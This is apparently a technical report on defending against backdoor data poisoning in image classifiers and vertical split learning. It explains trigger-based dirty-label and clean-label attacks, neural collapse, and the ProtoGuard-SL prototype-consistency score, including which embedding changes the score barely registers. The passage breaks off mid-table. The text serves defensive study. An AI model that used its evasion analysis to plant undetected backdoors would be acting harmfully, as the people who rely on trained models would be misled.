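# Detecting poisoned representations by their consistency with class prototypes

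## What are poisoned representations and class prototypes?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. An attacker who can alter or add some training examples can change what the trained model does without modifying the model directly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a documented campaign against Google's Gmail spam filter, in which attackers sent millions of emails so that later malicious mail would get past it. NIST also judges such attacks difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training.

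One response is to find and discard the poisoned examples before the final model is trained on them. This works only if poisoned examples differ from ordinary ones, and the difference may be invisible in the raw data. Some defences therefore look for it in the vectors that a neural network computes from the examples, and remove examples whose vectors do not fit the typical pattern of their class. *ProtoGuard-SL* (Shui, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the most explicit version of this approach.

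### Representations

The task in CIFAR-10, a standard test set in the field, is to sort small colour photographs into ten classes such as ships, cats and aeroplanes. A network receives each 32-by-32-pixel picture as 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. Each layer turns these into a new list of numbers, and the last list before the output can be quite short. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses one of 128 numbers. This last list is the picture's representation, or embedding. It is a vector, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 128 dimensions and measure its distance from other points.

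The final layer turns the representation into ten probabilities, one per class. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, write the classifier as *l* ∘ *h*, where *h* maps an input *x* to its representation *h*(*x*) and *l* is the final linear layer. Since *l* does little more than compute weighted sums, *h* has to do most of the separating of classes. Two photographs of ships can have similar representations even if they share almost no pixel values.

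A poisoned representation is one that the network computes from a poisoned example, or one that an attacker has altered directly.

### Backdoors and triggers

This report concerns poisoning that plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model output a class chosen by the attacker (the target class) whenever a particular pattern (the trigger) is present. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, illustrate it with a black square in the bottom right corner of an image and the target label 0. The attacker adds the square to some training images and changes their labels to 0. The owner of the data then trains a model in the usual way. In the training data the square nearly always appears with the label 0, so the model learns that association along with the legitimate ones. The trained model classifies unmarked images correctly but assigns almost any image with the square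 to class 0.

An attack can succeed with very little poisoned data. When Guo and colleagues added a corner pattern to 0.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images, about 150 of 50,000, the model assigned 99 percent of test images with the pattern to the target class. It still classified 93 percent of clean images correctly, so an owner who checked only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed the attack. Other triggers that researchers have used include faint patterns blended over the whole image, slight warping, a pair of sunglasses on a face, and, in sound recordings, a 21 kHz pulse, which is too high for humans to hear.

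The black-square recipe is dirty-label poisoning. An image of a 7 now has the label 0, and a person who looks at it can see the mismatch. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. NIST says this usually takes more poisoned examples but considers it the more realistic threat. Its example is malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared collection but antivirus software labels them. Clean-label attacks are harder because an image of a 0 already has the features a model needs to recognise a 0, so the trigger adds little. Some attackers first distort the image to make its natural features less useful.

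Dirty-label and clean-label poison pose different problems for a defender who compares representations. A dirty-label example has the content of one class and the label of another. A clean-label example has content that matches its label, plus something extra, so a search for mislabelled data won't find it.

### Class prototypes

A class prototype is one vector that stands for a whole class. Two ways of computing it are common. The mean averages each coordinate over all the examples. The coordinate-wise median sorts the values of each coordinate separately and takes the middle one. Five points in two dimensions, one of them an outlier, show how the choice matters:

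| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean example A | 4 | 1 |
| Clean example B | 5 | 2 |
| Clean example C | 6 | 1 |
| Clean example D | 5 | 0 |
| Outlier | −5 | 11 |
| Mean of all five | 3 | 3 |
| Coordinate-wise median of all five | 5 | 1 |

The outlier moves the mean to (3, 3), where no example lies. The median stays at (5, 1), which here is also the mean of the four clean points. If the outlier moves farther out, to (−50, 110), the mean shifts to (−6, 22.8) and the median doesn't change. This is why Shui and colleagues, who compute prototypes from data that may contain poison, use the median. Guo and colleagues can use the mean because they compute prototypes from examples known to be clean.

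The median resists poisoned points only while they make up less than half of the total. If three of the five points are at (−5, 11), the median is (−5, 11) too. Defenders usually assume this won't happen. In *SecureSplit*, Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026) assume that most training data are benign, because an attacker who poisoned the majority would be easy to notice. But the prototype depends on a single class, and a clean majority in the whole training set does not guarantee one in the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so a poison rate of 5 percent over the whole set is 2,500 images. If a dirty-label attacker moves these into the target class from other classes, they make up a third of that class. If a clean-label attacker alters images already in it, they make up half. The poisoned fraction of one class, called its class poison share (π), can therefore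 be ten times the poison rate.

### What the defender holds

Some defenders have only a suspect training set, perhaps one downloaded from the internet. They can inspect it, train on it, remove examples and retrain, but they have no examples known to be clean. The network that produces their representations was usually trained on the same data, so it may already contain the backdoor.

Other defenders also have a few verified clean examples. Guo and colleagues assume ten per class, or 100 images for CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues use 250 to 2,000 images for the same dataset and suggest that a defender could take the photographs themselves. These sets are too small to train an accurate classifier, but they can serve as a reference that the attacker has not touched.

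Vertical split learning puts the defender in a rather different position. It is a way for several organisations to train one model together when each knows different things about the same people. A bank and an insurer may share a large customer base and record different transactions; several hospitals may hold the scans, laboratory results and clinical histories of the same patients. If one imagines the combined data as a table with a row for each person, every organisation owns some of the columns, hence "vertical". None of them wants to hand its columns over. So each organisation, called a client, keeps its own small network (the bottom model), and a server holds the labels and trains the final classifier (the top model). Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *VFLIP*, break a round of training into five steps:

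1. The server picks a batch of examples and tells the clients which ones.
2. Each client runs its bottom model on its own features of those examples and sends the resulting embeddings to the server.
3. The server joins the clients' embeddings, typically end to end, and feeds the result to the top model, which predicts a class.
4. The server compares the predictions with the labels, updates the top model and sends each client a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how changes in its embeddings would affect the error.
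5. Each client uses the gradient to update its bottom model.

Image experiments imitate this by giving each client a part of every picture. A common arrangement has four clients, one of them malicious.

The malicious client can put a trigger into its own data or add one directly to the embeddings it sends. It is limited to clean-label poisoning because the labels never leave the server, so it cannot change them. It cannot see the labels either, so it has to work out which examples belong to the target class before it can poison them. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that a client can do this starting from a single known example of that class. The server cannot see the clients' data or their bottom models, but it can compute a prototype for each class from the embeddings it receives and its own labels, which it can trust.

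This position may be rare in practice. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that very few such systems are in real use. In a large collection of databases drawn from Wikidata, only 0.2 percent of the potential pairs matched record for record, as most methods require. Wikidata is an imperfect stand-in for company records, and two firms that both store customers' phone numbers would match far better. Still, the image tests of split-learning defences use benchmark pictures that researchers cut up for the purpose.

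### Four measures

Two of the usual measures describe the final model and two describe the detection of poison.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class |
| Main accuracy | Share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly |
| True positive rate | Share of poisoned training examples that the defence flags |
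| False positive rate | Share of clean training examples that the defence flags |

Qi and colleagues compute the attack success rate only on inputs from outside the target class. This is sensible because, if the target class is 0, a model that classifies a 0 containing the trigger as a 0 is correct.

Suppose a training set of 10,000 examples contains 500 poisoned ones, and a filter flags 450 of these together with 950 clean ones. Its true positive rate is 90 percent and its false positive rate is 10 percent, but two thirds of the examples it removes are clean. Because poisoned examples are rare, even a modest false positive rate removes a lot of clean data. Dou and colleagues encounter this problem with a filter that keeps only the half of the embeddings nearest the median. At the 1 percent poison rate of their main experiments, such a filter would discard almost half of the clean data even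 if it caught every poisoned example.

A high true positive rate alone is weak evidence that a defence works, because the defence may also flag many clean images. On CIFAR-10 with a corner-pattern trigger and a poison rate of 5 percent, Guo and colleagues found that two existing defences, ASD and DBD, each flagged at least 99 percent of the poisoned images but also 47 percent of the clean ones.

A low attack success rate is easier to misread, because it looks like proof that the defence found the poison. Qi and colleagues tested a detector called spectral signatures on pictures of German traffic signs, against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. The detector flagged 54.0 percent of the poisoned examples and 49.7 percent of the clean ones, which is little better than flagging pictures at random. Yet after they removed the flagged examples and retrained, the attack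 success rate fell from 70.0 to 7.1 percent. Removing about half the poison probably left too little to plant the backdoor, because Qi and colleagues had deliberately kept poison rates close to the minimum that each attack needs. Against SIG, a clean-label attack on the same signs, the detector did somewhat better, flagging 61.2 percent of the poisoned examples and 49.8 percent of the clean ones. But the attack success rate only fell from 52.9 to 49.6 percent, so judging by attack success alone would rank the two detection results in the wrong order.

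Other defences lower the attack success rate without looking for poisoned examples. NAD, for example, repairs the trained model, and it reduced WaNet's attack success rate to 0.3 percent on the traffic signs. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) points out that even a very low rate doesn't mean the backdoor's features have left the model. True and false positive rates are needed to tell whether a filter found the poison, but the main results of Shui and colleagues consist of main accuracy and attack success rate.

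### The detection hypothesis

Prototype-based detection rests on the idea that the representations of clean examples in a class all relate to the class prototypes in much the same way, while those of poisoned examples with the same label do not.

Detection by prototype consistency relies on two claims, and either can fail without the other. The first is that clean examples agree with their class prototype. If they do not, for example because the class contains very different things, any threshold strict enough to catch poison will also remove a lot of clean data, which raises the false positive rate. The second is that poisoned examples deviate from the prototype. If an attacker manages to place them among the clean ones, the true positive rate drops, however tightly the clean examples cluster. Poisoned examples may also agree very well with each other because they share a trigger, so agreement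 with the prototype marks an example as clean only if the prototype reflects the clean examples.

Shui and colleagues claim that poisoned embeddings "inevitably" disrupt the consistency of their class. Their direct evidence is plots for two attacks, which support a pattern but do not show that it must always hold. A result by Khaddaj and colleagues, cited by NIST, gives reason to doubt that it must. They found that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without assumptions about the attack. Shui and colleagues make one such assumption, that poisoned embeddings deviate from the prototypes, and an attacker who knows of it can try to violate it.

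## Why would clean representations of a class agree and poisoned ones deviate?

Two very different photographs of ships can have similar representations because training has brought them together. The best-documented account of this is neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of a classifier. It supports the claim that clean examples agree fairly well, but it casts doubt on the claim that poisoned examples deviate, because the same process can draw them towards the prototype of the target class.

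### Neural collapse

Training lowers a network's loss, a number that is high when the network gives little probability to the correct labels. The loss can keep falling after the network classifies every training example correctly, because the network can still become more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase. They trained networks of three common designs on seven image datasets, for 300 or 350 passes through the data, and recorded the representations at the last layer before the output. Four changes went together:

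1. The representations in each class moved closer and closer to their class mean.
2. The class means moved towards the most spread-out symmetrical arrangement possible, all equally far from the overall mean and with the same angle between any two.
3. The final layer's weights for each class came to point in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The network's decisions became almost the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

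With three classes, the symmetrical arrangement is an equilateral triangle around the overall mean, with 120 degrees between any two class means. In general, the cosine of the angle between two class means approaches −1/(*C* − 1), where *C* is the number of classes. For ten classes this is −1/9, or an angle of about 96 degrees.

To measure how far the classes have contracted, Papyan and colleagues compare two kinds of variation. Write *h* for the representation of one example, μ_c for the mean of its class and μ_G for the overall mean. The within-class covariance Σ_W and the between-class covariance Σ_B are

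Σ_W = average over all examples of (*h* − μ_c)(*h* − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

and the measure of collapse is Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/*C*. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and † marks the pseudoinverse, which does the work of division for matrices that have no ordinary inverse. In one dimension the measure is simply the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance and by the number of classes. Suppose one class has representations at 4 and 6 and another at −4 and −6. The class means are 5 and −5, the within-class variance is 1, the between-class variance is 25, and the measure is 0.02. If further training moves the points to ±4.9 and ±5.1, the measure falls to 0.0002.

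A simplified mathematical model may explain why training would do this. It treats the representation of each training example as a free variable, as if the network could place any input anywhere, and the best arrangement is the one that minimises the loss plus a penalty on large representations and weights. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) analysed a version in which representations cannot have negative entries, as in many real networks. They proved that, if the penalties are small enough, every best arrangement puts all examples of a class at a single point, and that the vectors for different classes have equal length and are perpendicular to one another. (Subtracting the overall mean from ten such vectors gives the cosine of −1/9.) Every ship would then have a cosine similarity of 1 with the ship prototype and 0 with the nine others, which is the ideal form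 of the pattern that Shui and colleagues look for.

Real networks only approach complete collapse. According to *MahaVar* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, it takes prolonged training beyond zero error, though the same geometric trends appear earlier in many kinds of network. The original experiments also used classes of equal size and left out data augmentation, the random cropping or flipping of images that is usual during training. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed that training examples collapse, but found that in a standard network on CIFAR-10, test examples did not. A filter that cleans the training set works on the examples that collapse most, but a defender who computes prototypes from clean images the network hasn't trained on should expect looser groups.

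### Two explanations of separation

Poisoned examples often separate from clean ones. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) plotted the target class of CIFAR-10 under a range of published attacks and found the clean and poisoned images in two separate clusters. Many defences rely on what they call the latent separability assumption, which holds that in a backdoored network, the clean and poisoned examples of the target class form distinct groups, while every other class forms only one. Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the separation, which they describe as heuristic and complementary.

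One explanation is that the network learns to respond very strongly to the trigger. To assign a ship with a trigger to the aeroplane class, it has to override everything in the picture that indicates a ship. Only poisoned examples contain the trigger, so this strong response sets them apart.

The other explanation is that the network learns a shortcut. Recognising aeroplanes and recognising a small black square are nearly unrelated tasks, and the square alone is enough to predict a poisoned image's label. The network can use one set of features for aeroplanes and another for the square, and training doesn't obviously reward it for giving clean and poisoned images similar representations.

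Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier uses three features. Its score for "aeroplane" is the aeroplane feature plus the trigger feature, its score for "ship" is the ship feature, and it predicts the class with the higher score.

| Image with the label "aeroplane" | Aeroplane feature | Ship feature | Trigger feature | Cosine with a clean aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean aeroplane | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
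| Ship with trigger, overwhelming signal | 0 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Ship with trigger, shortcut | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Ship with trigger, complete collapse | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four images get the label the attacker wants. The final layer assigns that label whenever the aeroplane score is the highest, and very different representations can produce that result.

The overwhelming-signal explanation fits dirty-label poisoning better than clean-label poisoning. If the attacker adds the trigger to correctly labelled images of aeroplanes, the trigger has no competing class to override during training. The shortcut explanation can still apply, particularly if the attacker has distorted the images to make their natural features less useful. In vertical split learning the attacker cannot change labels, so the overwhelming-signal explanation is the weaker of the two.

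### The pull of the label

The simplified model of neural collapse leaves out the content of the pictures, so the best arrangement of the representations depends only on each example's label. A ship labelled "aeroplane" therefore ends up at exactly the same point as a real aeroplane, with or without a trigger. No method that uses only these representations could detect the mislabelled ship (last row of the table).

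A real network cannot give inputs completely arbitrary representations, but one with enough capacity comes close. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which training representations collapsed even when all the labels were random. In their own experiments, Nguyen and colleagues gave random labels to between 2.5 and 40 percent of the images in several two-class problems. The more the network memorised these images, the more loosely the test images clustered, and at moderate levels the relation was roughly linear. Their explanation is that similar images naturally get similar representations, so a network that has to separate some of them becomes less consistent in general. Mislabelled data may therefore loosen the clean clusters while the mislabelled examples join the cluster of their new class. Backdoor poison is probably less disruptive than random labels, because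 the network can use the trigger to identify the poisoned images instead of memorising them one by one.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, applies the argument to backdoors. He reasons that collapse drives anything with the target label, including dirty-label poison, towards the target-class mean. He measured the result in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with a poison rate of 1 percent and class 0 (aeroplanes) as the target. The distances are measured in the last layer before the output, and "spread" is the typical distance of an image from the mean of its own group.

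| Group of images | Distance from group mean to clean aeroplane mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Clean aeroplanes | 0 | 2.2 |
| Clean images, nine other classes | 5.1 to 6.2 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Images with trigger, nine other classes | 1.1 to 1.8 | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| Aeroplanes with trigger | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The trigger moves images of every other class most of the way to the aeroplanes. An image's typical distance from the clean aeroplane mean is the square root of the sum of the squares of the offset and the spread in the table. For birds with the trigger, both are 1.1, so the distance is about 1.6, compared with 2.2 for clean aeroplanes. In eight of the nine other classes, the typical image with a trigger was closer to the clean aeroplane mean than the typical clean aeroplane was. A filter that removed the images farthest from this mean would have removed clean images first.

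Cosine similarity doesn't help much here. Granziol also reports the lengths of the mean vectors. Together with the distances, these lengths imply that the triggered images' means have cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 with the clean aeroplane mean, compared with 0.30 to 0.54 for the means of the other classes' clean images. In the invented example, a ship with a trigger would be at about (9, 0, 3), with a cosine of 0.95.

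The poisoned images still form tight groups slightly to one side of the clean aeroplanes, so a method that looks for an unusually compact cluster might find them where a distance-based method would not. Comparing them with all ten prototypes might also pick up the direction of the offset, which distance from a single mean ignores. Granziol tested neither, and the measurements come from one trigger, one network and one poison rate. Surprisingly, aeroplanes with the trigger lie farther from the clean mean than triggered images of any other class. Their mean vector is also longer than the clean aeroplanes' (6.7 against 5.2), as expected if the trigger added its own signal to an aeroplane's ordinary features. But cosine similarity ignores length, and the cosine between the two means is about 0.98.

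Granziol also proves a theorem about poison that resembles clean data. It applies to kernel regression, which predicts from similarity to the training examples and serves as a model of very wide networks. Let *r* be the distance between a triggered input and a tight cluster of poison, ℓ the distance over which inputs count as similar, and Δ*f* the change that the poison causes in the model's output. The poison adds curvature of (*r*²/ℓ⁴)(Δ*f*)² to the loss, which is a possible warning sign. When *r* is much smaller than ℓ, halving *r* cuts this curvature to a quarter but hardly changes Δ*f*, so as *r* shrinks, the attack stays effective while the added curvature vanishes. The theorem covers only curvature, so it does not prove that prototype methods must fail, but it shows that an effective backdoor need not leave an equally strong trace.

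Shui and colleagues describe something similar in split learning. Under the two attacks they plotted, clean and poisoned embeddings overlapped heavily, and the poisoned ones had only a slight tendency to deviate. They rely on comparison with all the class prototypes to make the difference clearer.

### Do triggers strengthen or weaken collapse?

Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict Granziol in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*. They argue that a backdoor disrupts collapse, because collapse is symmetrical and a backdoor treats one class differently from all the others. They compared clean and backdoored networks on four groups of measures, one for each of the four changes above. On German traffic signs, the measure of within-class variation rose from 0.16 in the clean network to 1.35 at a poison rate of 5 percent and 5.06 at 20 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred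 classes, it was 0.89 in the clean network, 0.92 at 1 percent and 0.88 at 5 percent. On CIFAR-10 there was no significant difference.

Granziol separates clean images from triggered ones and measures how far the triggered ones are from the clean mean. Gu and colleagues instead compute the mean and variation of the target class with its clean and poisoned examples mixed together, and average over all classes. A higher average could mean that poisoned examples in the target class are far from the clean ones, or that the clean classes have become more spread out, and we can't tell which from the average alone.

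Their traffic-sign results suggest that at least some of the effect occurs in the clean classes. They measured the share of training examples for which the network's decision differs from the nearest class mean, averaged over the classes. It was zero in the clean network and 16.8 percent at a poison rate of 20 percent. The dataset has 43 classes, so the target class can contribute at most 1/43, or 2.3 percentage points. Most of the disagreement must come from the other 42 classes, which contain only clean images. This would be a problem for a prototype filter because it weakens the claim that clean examples agree with their own class.

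Gu and colleagues also used an extreme amount of poison, moving a fixed share of every other class into the target class. If the classes were equal in size, a poison rate of 5 percent would make about two thirds of the target class poisoned, and 20 percent nearly nine tenths, so the "target-class mean" would mostly reflect the poison. In Granziol's experiment, the poison was at most about a tenth of the target class. The two papers don't conflict on CIFAR-10, the only dataset for which Granziol reports these distances. Granziol finds poisoned images close to the clean mean, and Gu and colleagues find no significant change in within-class variation. A direct test would measure the clean and poisoned members of the target class separately, in the same network, while varying the share of the class that is poisoned.

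### Which layer to look at

Both papers use representations from the last layer before the output, where the label should have the most influence. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, examined every layer instead. They ran six attacks on two image datasets with two network designs each. At each layer, they averaged the representations of some clean target-class images to get a centre, then computed the cosine similarity between this centre and the representations of other inputs that the network assigned to the target class.

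In the second half of the network, clean images approached the centre first. Triggered images stayed farther away until a later layer, where the trigger took effect and they moved close to the centre too. The gap was therefore widest at some layer in between, which the paper calls the critical layer. It often came before the last layer. With BadNets, an attack that uses a small patch as its trigger, clean and triggered images were already similar at the last layer before the classifier. The critical layer tended to be the one where clean images moved the most towards the centre, or one of the two layers before it, so a defender can locate it with clean images alone.

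This helps to reconcile the evidence, because the network may represent poisoned ship images as ships through most of its layers and as aeroplanes only near the end. A detector that Jebreel and colleagues built on three layers around the critical one flagged all of the triggered traffic signs, averaged over the six attacks, and 5.9 percent of the clean ones. Activation clustering, an older defence that uses the layer before the classifier, flagged 24.7 percent of the triggered signs and 12.3 percent of the clean ones. The two methods differ in more than the choice of layer, so the comparison shows only that the layers around the critical one contain enough information to detect the triggered signs.

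The implications for filtering a training set are less clear. This study used test images, and at test time a triggered input normally comes from a class other than the target, even if the attacker used clean-label poisoning during training. Its early-layer representations can reveal it because its content doesn't match the target class. A clean-label training example has content that matches the target class at every layer, so its early-layer representations need not deviate in this way.

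In split learning, the defender has little choice of layer because the server sees whatever the clients send. In the experiments of Shui and colleagues, this is the output of a four-layer bottom model, with three more layers to follow. Neural collapse describes the end of a network, so it gives less reason to expect tight clean groups at this point. But the label should also have less influence on where poisoned examples fall. If an attacker adds the trigger directly to the embeddings, part of the deviation is the attacker's choice and not something the network has learned.

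### How the network was trained

How strongly the trigger affects the network also matters. In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much individual neurons change their output when a trigger appears in an image. Across different attacks, detectors and poison rates on CIFAR-10, larger changes in the most responsive neurons correlated with better detection (a correlation of 0.71). When they lowered the poison rate from 5 to 1 percent and halved the strength of a blended trigger, clean and poisoned images overlapped more, and the average AUC of two detectors fell from about 0.98 to about 0.7. AUC is the probability that a random poisoned example looks more suspicious than a random clean one. These results match what the overwhelming-signal explanation predicts, although the correlation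 leaves about half of the variation in detection unexplained.

A defender can train the network to respond more to the attacker's trigger, even without being able to strengthen the trigger itself. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method originally meant to improve accuracy on new data. At each step it finds the small change in the network's weights that would raise the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that worse point. Zhang and colleagues found that SAM left poisoned images farther from the centre of the clean target class than ordinary training did. SAM also raised the silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are compact and far apart, from 0.19 to 0.32 for BadNets and from 0.28 to 0.54 for an attack that uses a different, nearly invisible trigger for each image.

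SAM also made the clean images of a class vary more, which works against the other half of the hypothesis, that clean representations agree. The paper therefore adds a step that scales down representations along the directions in which clean images vary most, estimated from clean reference images. With spectral signatures as the detector and a trigger blended over the whole image, the share of poisoned examples flagged rose from 32.9 percent to 90.6 percent with SAM alone, 60.4 percent with the rescaling alone, and 94.6 percent with both. How far poisoned examples deviate thus depends on how the defender chooses to train the model, before examining any representations. In split learning, the server controls only part of that training, because a malicious client trains its own bottom model.

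Very weak attacks remain difficult to detect. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, the detectors found fewer than 60 percent of the poisoned examples on average, even with SAM. But the average attack success rate was only 31.8 percent, so many of these backdoors had not fully formed.

### Theory that assumes separation

Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, offer a mathematical guarantee that assumes clean and poisoned representations are separated. A guarantee that derived this separation from the way networks learn would answer the question of why they separate. Their defence is for continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks and each new batch of data may contain poisoned examples. It splits the representations of each class into two clusters and marks the more compact one as suspect, on the grounds that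 a shared trigger makes poisoned examples resemble each other. If the split looks too even to be informative, it leaves the class whole.

The analysis depends on two assumptions about each poisoned class. Let μ_c and μ_p be the centres of the clean and poisoned representations, and let σ_c and σ_p be bounds on their typical distances from these centres.

- Concentration: the average squared distance from the centre is at most σ_c² for clean examples and σ_p² for poisoned ones.
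- Separation: the distance between the centres, ‖μ_c − μ_p‖, is greater than σ_c + σ_p.

The theorem concludes that, with enough examples, the two clusters are very likely to match the clean and poisoned groups. But it assumes concentration and separation, which together make up the detection hypothesis, so it adds only that clustering can find groups that are already distinct. The proof of even this has a gap, because it estimates each centre by averaging over the clean and poisoned examples separately, which requires already knowing the split that the clustering is meant to find. Distinct centres also don't guarantee that every example is closer to its own group's centre. If each group varies along the line between the centres in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the centres are 0.21 apart, both assumptions hold, yet about 15 percent of each group lies closer to the wrong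 centre.

Granziol's measurements show that separation can fail in a real network. For birds with the trigger, the centres were 1.1 apart, while the two spreads added up to 3.3. None of the other classes met the condition either.

These measurements don't refute the defence, because Lin and colleagues take their representations from a large image network that was trained on other data and then frozen. Poisoned labels never influence this network, so they cannot pull a mislabelled ship towards the aeroplanes, and the counter-argument from collapse does not apply. The two explanations of separation don't apply either, since a frozen network never learns to associate the trigger with a label. The remaining explanation is simply that a ship with a small patch still looks like a ship. All three attacks they tested change labels, so this may account for much of the result. On CIFAR-100 with BadNets,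 filtering alone held the attack success rate to 3.2 percent, but accuracy on clean images was only 55.7 percent, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the removal of many clean but difficult examples. The full system, which relabels and recovers some of the removed images, had an attack success rate of 0.07 percent and a clean accuracy of 90.2 percent.

Clean-label poison would be harder to detect with a frozen network, because an aeroplane with a small patch still looks like an aeroplane. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may do worse when poisoned examples still closely resemble clean ones, and that they have not tested it against attackers who deliberately preserve that resemblance.

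## How is consistency with the prototypes measured?

ProtoGuard-SL, the split-learning defence by Shui and colleagues, gives each embedding a deviation score. The score is high when the embedding's similarities to the class prototypes are unusual for its labelled class.

### From embedding to score

Write E_k for the embedding of example *k*, y_k for its label and *C* for the number of classes. The calculation has four steps:

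1. For each class *c*, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of all embeddings with that label. This is the class prototype, p_c = Median{E_k : y_k = *c*}.
2. For each embedding, the server computes the cosine similarity to every prototype. The results form the consistency vector, v_k = [cos(E_k, p_1), …, cos(E_k, p_C)].
3. For each class, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the consistency vectors with that label. This is the class's reference pattern, m_c = Median{v_k : y_k = *c*}.
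4. The deviation score is the Euclidean distance between an embedding's consistency vector and the reference pattern of its labelled class, s_k = ‖v_k − m_{y_k}‖.

The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is *a*·*b*/(‖*a*‖‖*b*‖). It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Suppose three classes have the prototypes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A clean embedding from class 1, (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), has a length of 0.911. Its cosine with the first prototype is 0.9/0.911, and its whole consistency vector is about (0.99, 0.11, 0.11). A suspect embedding that also has the label 1, (0.6, 0.6, 0.1), gives about (0.70, 0.70, 0.12). If the clean vector serves as the reference pattern, the suspect's deviation score is

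√((0.70 − 0.99)² + (0.70 − 0.11)² + (0.12 − 0.11)²) ≈ 0.66.

About four fifths of the sum under the root comes from the middle term, because the suspect is as similar to class 2 as to its own class.

The reference pattern describes a typical member of the class, which lies some distance from the prototype. An embedding at exactly (1, 0, 0) has the consistency vector (1, 0, 0) and a deviation score of 0.16, so an embedding can look suspicious because it is too close to its prototype. This might help detect the triggered images that Granziol measured, many of which were closer to the clean mean than the clean images were, but the difference in cosine would probably be small.

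### Why compare with every class?

A simpler score would be the distance between an embedding and its own prototype. We can see what this leaves out by adding a fourth coordinate for something unrelated to the three classes, such as an odd background, which is 0 for every prototype. The table compares the two embeddings above with an unusual but clean member of class 1.

| Embedding with the label 1 | Consistency vector | Distance to own prototype | Deviation score |
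|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean: (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0) | (0.99, 0.11, 0.11) | 0.17 | 0 |
| Unusual clean: (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) | (0.70, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Suspect: (0.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0) | (0.70, 0.70, 0.12) | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The unusual clean embedding is slightly farther from its own prototype than the suspect is, so distance makes it look more suspicious. Cosine similarity to that prototype can't separate them either, because it is 0.70 for both. Only the second entry of the consistency vector separates them, by showing that the suspect resembles class 2. Ablation tests by Shui and colleagues also suggest that comparing an embedding with all classes helps, since attacks succeeded more often without this comparison.

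Other methods use the same cosines but keep less of the information in them. Guo and colleagues check only whether the most similar prototype matches the label. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) subtracts an embedding's similarity to the prototype of its labeled class from its highest similarity to any prototype. This margin suits the attack the paper studies, which changes labels but not images, because a dog labeled "cat" should match the dog prototype better. But the suspect in the table has a margin of 0, just like the clean embeddings. Detecting poison that lies halfway between two classes requires the full vector of cosines.

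When there are many classes, the full vector can give clean examples high scores, because the Euclidean distance adds up the small variations in every entry. If each entry typically differs from the reference by 0.05, a clean embedding scores about 0.16 with ten classes and 0.5 with a hundred, the latter nearly as high as the suspect's score. The distance also gives every entry the same weight. A deviation of 0.1 counts equally in trucks' similarity to the car prototype and in their similarity to the frog prototype, even though the first may vary a lot among clean examples and the second hardly at all.

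### Changes that barely affect the score

Multiplying an embedding by a positive number *t* does not change its deviation score, as long as the prototypes and reference patterns stay fixed, because cos(*t*E, p) = cos(E, p). The score therefore would not detect a trigger that only lengthened the embedding.

The other is a change at right angles to the embedding and to every prototype. Let δ be such a change and let *r* be its size relative to the embedding, so that ‖δ‖ = *r*‖E‖. Since δ is perpendicular to each prototype, (E + δ)·p_c = E·p_c. Since it is perpendicular to E, Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖E + δ‖ = ‖E‖√(1 + *r*²). Dividing one by the other shows that

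cos(E + δ, p_c) = cos(E, p_c)/√(1 + *r*²) for every class *c*.

All the cosines shrink by the same factor, which is about 1 − *r*²/2 for small *r*. A change of the same size towards another class's prototype has a much larger effect. In the next table, the embedding starts at (1, 0, 0, 0), and the reference pattern is (1, 0, 0).

| Relative size *r* | Factor 1/√(1 + *r*²) | Score after a perpendicular change | Score after a change towards class 2 |
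|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.981 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
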